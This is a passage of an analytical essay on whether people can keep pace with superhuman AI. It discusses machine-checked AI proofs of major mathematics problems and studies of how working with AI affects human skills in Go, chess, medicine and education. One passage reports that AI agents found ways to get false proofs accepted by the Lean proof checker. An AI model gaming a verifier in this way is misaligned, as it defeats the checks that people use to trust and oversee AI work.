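Neither side can settle the dispute with an example, because nobody can describe an idea that people cannot have. AI models might provide indirect evidence. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these *xeno-representations*, meaning everything a model represents that people cannot interpret.

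AI concepts beyond human understanding are so far hypothetical. In one imagined case, the same pattern of activity appears inside a model when it processes a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. A person might say that all three overturn an expectation, but the model could be tracking something more precise. Researchers could easily have missed patterns like this because they usually start with a human concept, such as deception, and look for activity that matches it.

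Pierucci and colleagues propose to find one by looking for a pattern that recurs reliably and that changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way when researchers alter it. The pattern would count as a candidate if attempts to put it into words kept failing or giving different answers. Researchers could then know where the pattern was and what it did without knowing what it meant.

The paper also contains a mathematical argument that some distinctions have no finite description. Finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a model has infinitely many possible internal states, the ways of sorting those states into two groups can't all be numbered like this, so some of them have no finite description. But most of these sortings would play no part in the model's behaviour, and a real model has a finite number of states, so a long enough list could describe any way of sorting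 them. The limit also applies to descriptions that AI systems write, so it is poor evidence of a gap between them and people.

Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that people will be able to verify AI's discoveries before they can comprehend them. Similarly, doctors could check that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. An AI-designed drug or a computer-checked proof that nobody understood would be compatible with Deutsch's view, since he expects people to lack concepts they have not yet created.

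A xeno-representation that people still couldn't interpret after a century would be more troubling, but he could still say that they needed more time. He admitted to Patel that his theory is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. By his own standard, his critics would have to explain why the failure was unavoidable.

An existing method might help test whether language can capture the patterns in a model's internal activity. It turns the activity into a written description, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If even book-length descriptions left out whatever made a pattern useful, that would suggest that the pattern can't be put into words. A person might still learn to recognise it with practice, as people recognise smells they can't describe.

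Successful translations would support Deutsch's case, and chess grandmasters have already learned some concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system. But no number of successes could prove that people can understand everything, because the successes would only include concepts that people are able to learn.

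## Mathematics as a test of human understanding

In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs that a computer could check but no person had understood. An expert normally checks work by understanding it, so it is hard to say which ability she would lose first, checking or understanding, if the work became too difficult. In mathematics checking can be done without understanding, which makes it the clearest recent test of premise 4, the claim that AI's help will not let people keep pace.

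### From one counterexample to 722 manuscripts

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

The model collected many steps, each exactly one unit long, and then found a set of points where taking one of these steps from a point usually leads to another point in the set. Erdős's grid does this with whole-number coordinates. The model replaced the whole numbers with ever larger number systems, which contain many more steps of length one.

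Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a shorter version of the proof, which they verified, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. One of them, Will Sawin, simplified the argument after reading the original. In their version, the number of pairs is at least *n* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is about 6 × 10^−38. This guarantees twice as many pairs as points only once the number of points has about five trillion trillion trillion digits, so nobody could have discovered the result by drawing examples. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that other researchers adapted the method within a week to disprove another major conjecture. In this case, people kept pace with AI by checking, understanding, improving and reusing its proof.

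Timothy Gowers, a co-author of that paper and a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved at its first attempt a problem on which he had already spent considerable time. He found this "not particularly pleasant". But in August he observed that AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, found by drawing on wide knowledge and exploring unlikely paths. As a harder test, he proposed proving theorems by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight.

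OpenAI's next, more ambitious result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that it can. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When Gamburd wrote, not long afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it.

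Alberto, in *Millennium Pastimes*, describes this as the "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force also acts on the fluid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result in November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, still called their result a "claimed solution" on 30 November.

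On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results. Reported totals differ mainly because sources count different things. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, or 719 after OpenAI withdrew three. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give 372 as the number of open problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully or partly, so each family seems to correspond roughly to one problem. Understanding AI's figure of 706 results may reflect later withdrawals. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate would be about 9%, and each solution it found took an average of three hours of computing.

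Only 162 of the manuscripts came with a Lean proof. The other 560 depended on human readers to check them, and all three that OpenAI withdrew were in this group. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs were wrong and that the list was too disorganised to search.

Another Millennium problem asks whether Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the forces between elementary particles, rests on sound mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders can't follow the proof because of the company's decision, not because of the limits of the human mind.

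### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out at a rate that a standard formula predicts closely. The formula gives about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, and the square root of one million is 1,000.

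The announcement surprised almost everyone. A month earlier Terence Tao, whom many consider the world's best living mathematician, had guessed that humans and AI might find a proof by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Professional forecasters had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

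Alpöge and Claude did different parts of the work. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the announcement, in which Alpöge recalls steering the search towards a promising analogy, after which Claude began to leave him "in awe". He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also admitted he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

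Within a day, on 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's library of known theorems, certified the statement and the proof as correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo and found no errors, and he links to separate checks by Andrew Sutherland at MIT. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

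The theorem is about as certain as a computer can make it, but the Clay Institute's prize committee has not yet accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The Institute's rules require publication in a suitable journal or similar outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

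### How a proof checker works

Suppose you want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2*a* and 2*b*. You then need a whole number whose double is 2*a* + 2*b*, and you offer *a* + *b*. The proof checker Lean confirms that 2(*a* + *b*) equals 2*a* + 2*b* by applying a rule of arithmetic already proved from the basic axioms. Lean would have rejected the proof if you had offered *a* + *b* + 1.

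A long proof consists of millions of steps like this. Lean's kernel, the part that checks them, is small because logic has few rules, however long the proof is. It checks every step, including those that look obvious, and doesn't judge whether an argument is convincing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this with AI models, which work statistically and can produce a plausible argument with a gap in it. Checking Claude's proof with Lean is therefore quite different from asking a second AI model to review it.

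Lean was already useful before AI wrote proofs that were beyond people's ability to check, because mathematicians had begun to write such proofs themselves. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked Lean's users in 2020 to check one of his proofs because hardly anyone knew the area well enough to do so. They confirmed after six months that it was correct.

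### What a checked proof leaves open

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if it proves the wrong statement. DeMillo and Lipton, computer scientists who have criticised the formal checking of proofs since the 1970s, give the example of Euler's formula for solid shapes. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. This is true for a cube or a pyramid, but the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. The formula is true only for shapes without such holes and hollows, and mathematicians took about a century to define the right class. If an AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, it might prove something easier than the question people asked.

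In the Riemann case, the checkers largely ruled this out. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and they confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The definition takes only a few lines, though it builds on other definitions in the library. A person who wants to know what the computer confirmed can read those lines without reading the other 17 million.

The checking software may also contain mistakes. DeMillo and Lipton report that over the summer AI agents found ways to get false proofs past Lean. Its kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and nanoda, a separately written checker, also missed the error. This is a serious objection to relying on one or even two programs. But by 26 November a shortened version of the Riemann proof had passed six checkers, and Mint reports that two of them have been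 formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs also need checking, so people must still trust some software, but far less than the summer's failures would suggest. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that.

The code can also differ from the text that people read. In a study published on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the argument in the 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

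If so, the theorem is probably still correct, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's argument is. A mathematician could spend months learning that argument and then find an error in a step that Lean never checked. To rely on the check, she would have to read the code, or someone would have to show that each step in the paper matches part of the code. People who read only explanations of AI's work face the same problem whenever nobody has compared the explanations with the work.

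### Twenty-four years of reading

Reading all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours. A mathematician who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would finish in about 24 years.

That figure was out of date five days after the announcement. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted two much shorter versions of the proof.

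| Lean proof | Lines | Working days at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 616,000 | 214 |
| Riemann, original | 17,000,000 | 5,903 |
| Riemann, readable edition | 300,000 | 104 |
| Riemann, compact edition | 76,000 | 26 |

Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original. Most of the original's length came from how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, not from what the theorem required. A reader would probably need much more than ten seconds for each line of the compact edition, because its editors fit the argument into as few lines as they could. Even so, reading the proof now looks like a year's work or less, while reading the original would have taken most of a career.

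A person can also read every line of the proof without understanding it, just as the clerk can repeat an AI system's calculation by hand without learning what it was about. The outline is clear, though. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and some fairly standard steps that follow from it. The estimate gives an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, those sums would exceed the bound somewhere, so the estimate implies that the hypothesis is true.

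Human accounts of the hard estimate remain incomplete. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the estimate to thirteen assumptions and does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation but also omits the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. Twelve days after the announcement, mathematicians could explain why the theorem follows from the estimate, but both accounts still relied on the computer's check for the estimate itself.

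Twelve days is a very short time to understand a major proof, so this doesn't show that people can't. AI is helping them try. Sernau used Claude to shorten the proof, and Rubinstein used AI to explain it. According to Premise 4, such help won't be enough. So far, the Riemann proof is evidence against that premise when it comes to checking proofs, but it is still unclear whether AI can help people enough to understand them.

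### Whether people can digest the proofs

Tao worries that people will receive answers without doing the work that makes them useful. Alberto summarises Tao's view as holding that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician, and that a proof loses much of its value without that struggle. Alberto adds that experts would rather develop one proof themselves than read ten afterwards. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao has also warned that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" mathematics by discouraging people from looking for more insightful routes to the same result.

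A mathematician with 45 years' experience agrees, in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, that understanding a proof and extending it to new uses matter as much as finding it, and blames the profession for giving more prestige to finding proofs. This view has a long history, and Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

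Digestion can preserve understanding but may not replace everything people learned by solving problems. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that mathematicians used to come up with new conjectures while failing to prove old ones. If AI settles the old ones in hours, people may also lose the practice that taught them which questions were worth asking.

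Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, thinks that whether a proof uses computers matters less than whether a person still understands why the theorem is true. He ranks proofs on a staircase, with less human understanding at each higher step. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the strategy themselves. In August 2026 Buckmaster explained to Tao, in a half-hour telephone call, the main ideas of his and Alpöge's machine-assisted work on fluids. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stood a step higher, because machines had assembled its strategy and nobody was known to have read it all. Gamburd expected the next step to be proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. He argues that developers reward a model when a proof checker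 accepts its proof, not when a person can read it.

For five days in November, the Riemann proof seemed to have reached that step. Sernau shortened it quickly, which suggests that unreadable first drafts can be made readable. A developer can easily reward a model for writing shorter proofs, since a computer can count lines. Rewarding it for clarity is harder, and the compact edition shows that a short proof can still be difficult to read.

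Gamburd may also exaggerate how closely certainty and understanding went together in the past. He says the distance between them was zero for three centuries, apart from a few disputed exceptions. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that nobody expects one mathematician to hold in mind the whole classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry that many people proved in pieces. But someone had understood each of those pieces, whereas nobody has yet published a full human account of the hard part of the Riemann proof.

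Peter Sarnak of Princeton has proposed a test of how much AI depends on human ideas. In the version that Gamburd describes, developers would give a prover no outside data or theory, hand it a deep conjecture as its author first stated it, and ask whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because the known proofs of such conjectures rely on theories that people built up over generations. The 2026 results do not settle whether he is right, because the models had learned from the mathematical literature. The unit distance proof and the Riemann proof both use concepts that people invented, so specialists can study them, which is mildly encouraging for human understanding. A system that passed Sarnak's test might produce proofs that use concepts of its own.

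The volume of work may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any single proof. If a specialist needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts, one reader would take about 14 years and a hundred readers about seven weeks. Even the hundred would fall behind if releases of that size came every month. In *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, therandomarchivist reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released 16 more papers between them from 23 to 25 November, but no other source here confirms this.

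### What an unread proof is worth

DeMillo and Lipton call a proof that a machine has verified but no human can read "an intellectual dead end". In their view, a proof is a message from one mathematician to others, who criticise it, teach it and borrow its methods. Lean reports only whether a proof is verified. They think a manuscript is practically worthless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

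A single bit can still be very useful. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Once it is proved, every correct result in them that assumed only the hypothesis becomes a theorem, even if nobody ever understands the proof. The unit distance result also shows that a machine's proof can become the kind of message DeMillo and Lipton value, once people have digested it. Their objection applies to proofs that nobody digests, and they are right that publishing hundreds at once makes it more likely that some will go undigested.

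Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more excited by the October results, though he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering. Even on a billion numbers, it would in theory save far less than a billionth of the work. Aaronson still expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers (his count), they could use them to do many new things, some practical. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" the understanding and applying to AI as well.

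That exception matters a great deal to the wider argument. If only people could turn new ideas into technology, companies would have a strong interest in keeping mathematicians able to understand those ideas. If AI can do that too, progress no longer depends on human understanding, and people pay for that understanding because they value it or need it for control.

The economist Filipe Campante expects experts to become more valuable. He and his colleagues ran an experiment in which one group of readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards, these readers trusted all news sources less, including their own newspaper, but they visited it more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante explains that when truth becomes harder to recognise, people will pay more for a source that can still help them recognise it,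 even if less well than before. He thinks people will similarly need mathematicians to tell them whether AI's proofs are correct.

The comparison fits mathematics less well than news. Lean can confirm a proof without an expert reading it, but no small program can do the same for a news photograph. Mathematicians would therefore have to sell explanation more than verification, and AI is already helping to write the explanations. Campante's argument is stronger for the 560 manuscripts without Lean proofs, and for confirming that a formal statement means what people think it means. His argument also requires that experts can still follow the work, which he partly acknowledges when he grants that AI will degrade their expertise.

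Binder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI has recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. He compares mathematicians to professional Go players after AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Go players could carry on because Go is a contest between people, with tournament rules that protect the players. Mathematicians lack that protection because mathematics is cumulative, and once a person or an AI has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

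Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, said after the October release that it had annihilated his field of research and that he had wept. Revue21's *Maths et IA*, which reports this, sees some of Anders's Promethean shame in such reactions but argues that the protest is about more than wounded pride. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, said the next day that he was quite confident AI would very soon be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* before any of the autumn's results, and many of them were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least for the near future.

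### Fields without a proof checker

The checker that lets people verify AI's proofs also helps developers train the systems that write them, because developers can use it to see, with almost no effort, which attempts worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability will not spread far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

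Defector suggests ranking fields by how far they rely on pure deduction. Theoretical computer science is close to mathematics, and AI has already produced a series of major results there. Physics needs experiments to decide between equally consistent theories, and biology needs laboratory work. AI may therefore advance more slowly in these fields, but people can still check much of what it produces without understanding it, as doctors did with aspirin. A clinical trial takes years, though, and may miss a side effect that appears after ten years.

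Other work has neither a proof checker nor a clear experiment. Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a plan to reduce traffic without hurting local shops. No proof checker can confirm that the plan is right. The council can try it, but if trade falls the following year, a recession or a new shopping centre might be the cause. Its members may also disagree about how much trade they would give up for quieter streets, which would leave them without an agreed statement to prove. Software falls somewhere between mathematics and this kind of planning, and judging an AI system's own conduct is harder still.

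In these fields, people can verify AI's work only by understanding it or by trusting someone who does. Mathematics is therefore an unusually favourable case for keeping up with AI, at least in checking its work, but even there human understanding has fallen behind.

The lack of a checker also makes AI's explanations less useful. When Sernau and Claude cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, Rubinstein could confirm that nothing essential was missing, because the shorter version still had to pass the same test. If an AI system reduced a thousand-page analysis of a pension reform to ten clear pages, it might leave out an assumption the result depended on, and a minister who read only the summary would have no equivalent test to run.

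## Learning from AI and losing skills to it

There is no proof checker for an AI system's ten-page summary of a pension reform, but a minister who knows pensions well might still notice a missing assumption. Premise 4, the claim that AI's help will not let people keep pace, therefore depends partly on how working with AI affects people's own abilities. If they learn from it, they will be better able to follow and check what it does, but if they stop practising because it does the work for them, they may lose the knowledge that checking requires.

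### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion of the board game Go, in four games out of five. Lee said the program had made him realise that he "must study Go more". Other professionals seem to have drawn the same conclusion.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. In every position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

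Scores changed little for 66 years, then began to climb after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and professionals gained superhuman programs to study with. Allowing for differences between players, the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before improved by 1.1 points on average, and all other moves improved by 0.6 points. These gains are larger than they look, because the study covers the first 60 moves of each game and a player makes 30 of them. If the gains added up, 0.6 points a move would be worth about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

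Players had apparently learned something general about the game, rather than only memorising the programs' favourite moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer followed any recorded sequence. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped. The study cannot prove that AI caused the improvement, but it is hard to think of another event in 2016 and 2017 that would have ended 66 years of flat performance.

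The professionals still did not catch up. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* says they improved, but "maybe not enough to consistently beat superhuman AIs". They also had an unusual reason to learn, because tournament rules exclude AI and players must rely on what they know. An accountant who can always use software has less reason to learn what it does.

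### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and teach them to people.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every move:

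minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, tends to leave most of them at zero, which helps isolate a single idea. For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers kept an idea for teaching only if example positions helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions, and if the idea fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. These filters removed about 98% of the candidate ideas.

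Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

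In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which drew an enemy pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which in one continuation justified a queen sacrifice a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. He or she had solved none of the first four puzzles, but then solved two of four new ones of the same kind.

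All four players improved, one of them by only one puzzle. No comparison group attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the second set may have been easier. The experiment does show that people can learn some ideas that a superhuman system found without human help. Because the filters selected teachable ideas, it provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's other ideas people could learn.

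### Doctors with the AI switched off

The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Scientific American that AI that flags possible cancers could make clinicians look more closely and so become better doctors. Such systems already exist for colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

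Four Polish centres introduced one of these systems at the end of 2021 and used it only on certain dates. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the system switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before it arrived.

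The doctors may not have lost skill. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

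Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. When dismissing another explanation, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much so quickly. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the patients may still have been worse off, but the doctors might recover much faster than if they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

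A longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the installation improved, even in rooms without the system. Weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the AI system and that no beginners took part. This study and the Polish one together leave open whether AI weakens experienced doctors' skills. The Polish result justifies a proper trial but is not enough to conclude that deskilling has happened.

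### Learning with the answers available

Beginners have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. There is also better evidence about them, from experiments that randomly assign people to use AI.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot and others used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers and had information from teachers about common mistakes. A third group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, though they did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well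 as the third group.

The tutor therefore removed the harm without making the students better at mathematics. The large gain in their practice scores disappeared when they worked alone, so good results with AI don't reliably show what someone has learned.

Adults can have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The difference in scores was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would put the average AI user below roughly 77% of those who worked without it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), people who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. These results matter to companies that expect developers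 to review AI-written code.

Other recent trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another set of trials, totaling 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

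These results suggest that asking for explanations helps people learn and asking for answers does not. But only the Turkish students were assigned a type of chatbot, while the other participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may already be more motivated or more able, and might have learned more however they used it. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that the tool's design affects learning, though schools would still have to stop students from switching to an ordinary chatbot.

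### The enfeeblement loop

Some writers fear that small losses like these will lead to larger ones. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this *enfeeblement*, the gradual erosion of human abilities and agency through overdependence on AI. People hand a task to AI because it is quicker. They practise less, so their skill declines. Doing the task themselves then becomes harder, so they hand over more. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but Grey and Segerie think society could eventually lose so much of the knowledge needed to manage without AI that going back would be practically impossible.

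Experiments support only part of this loop. There is good evidence that people who delegate while learning can learn less, at least over periods from an hour to a few weeks. The evidence that delegation weakens the skills of existing experts is disputed, as the colonoscopy studies show. The claim that weaker skill leads to more delegation is plausible, since someone who cannot do a task has little choice but to ask for help. But it is mostly an assumption, because none of these trials checked whether the people who had learned less later relied on AI more. Professional Go players instead reacted to a humiliating loss by studying harder. Nobody has tested the prediction that a whole society could reach a point of no return.

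Even if every link is real, the loop may stop by itself. Suppose a woman gives AI one more hour of her weekly work, and the loss of practice leads her to hand over another half hour, then another quarter of an hour, and so on. She ends up delegating two extra hours in total. She would hand over everything only if each extra hour led to at least another full hour. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

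People could also become dependent on AI without any such loop. As AI improves, they have more reason to use it even if their own skills stay the same. New learners may then practise less than earlier ones did. *When the Scaffold Stays On* finds that newer cohorts practise in a different style from older ones, and that this is not because established users have taken up AI. The paper does not show that AI caused the difference. An expert who has stopped practising can often recover her skill, but a profession in which nobody under forty ever learned it would first have to find people to teach it.

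Grey and Segerie also suggest that people may lose the ability to recognise when AI's advice is bad. That would hurt their chances of keeping pace more than losing the ability to do the work themselves would. The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned, which is a mild warning of this.

### When a person stops adding anything

People who keep all their skills may still have nothing to contribute to a team with a machine, as chess players discovered over about twenty years.

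In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played Veselin Topalov in a chess match in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing their machines and argued that a good way of working with computers could matter more than strength at chess.

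The advantage of such teams faded as chess programs improved. Few people ran careful tests, so there is no agreed date for when it ended, but by the late 2010s a person seemed to add little or nothing at normal playing speeds. Correspondence players are still allowed to use programs and can take days over each move, and nearly all their top-level games now end in draws.

The same pattern appears in many other tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

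A simple model shows why a person's contribution can become harmful as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI system's mistakes but sometimes overrules it when it is right. The last column shows how often she can wrongly overrule it before the team does worse than the AI alone.

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she can afford to overrule |
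|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 10 of 980 (1.0%) |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 of 999 (0.05%) |

A person who checks an AI system's answers and wrongly overrules 3% of the right ones can improve a system that is 90% accurate, but she will harm one that is 98% accurate. A growing capability gap can therefore stop her from being useful as a corrector even if she never loses any skill. She would have to learn when to trust the system, which is a different skill from doing the task and may be harder to practise when mistakes are rare.

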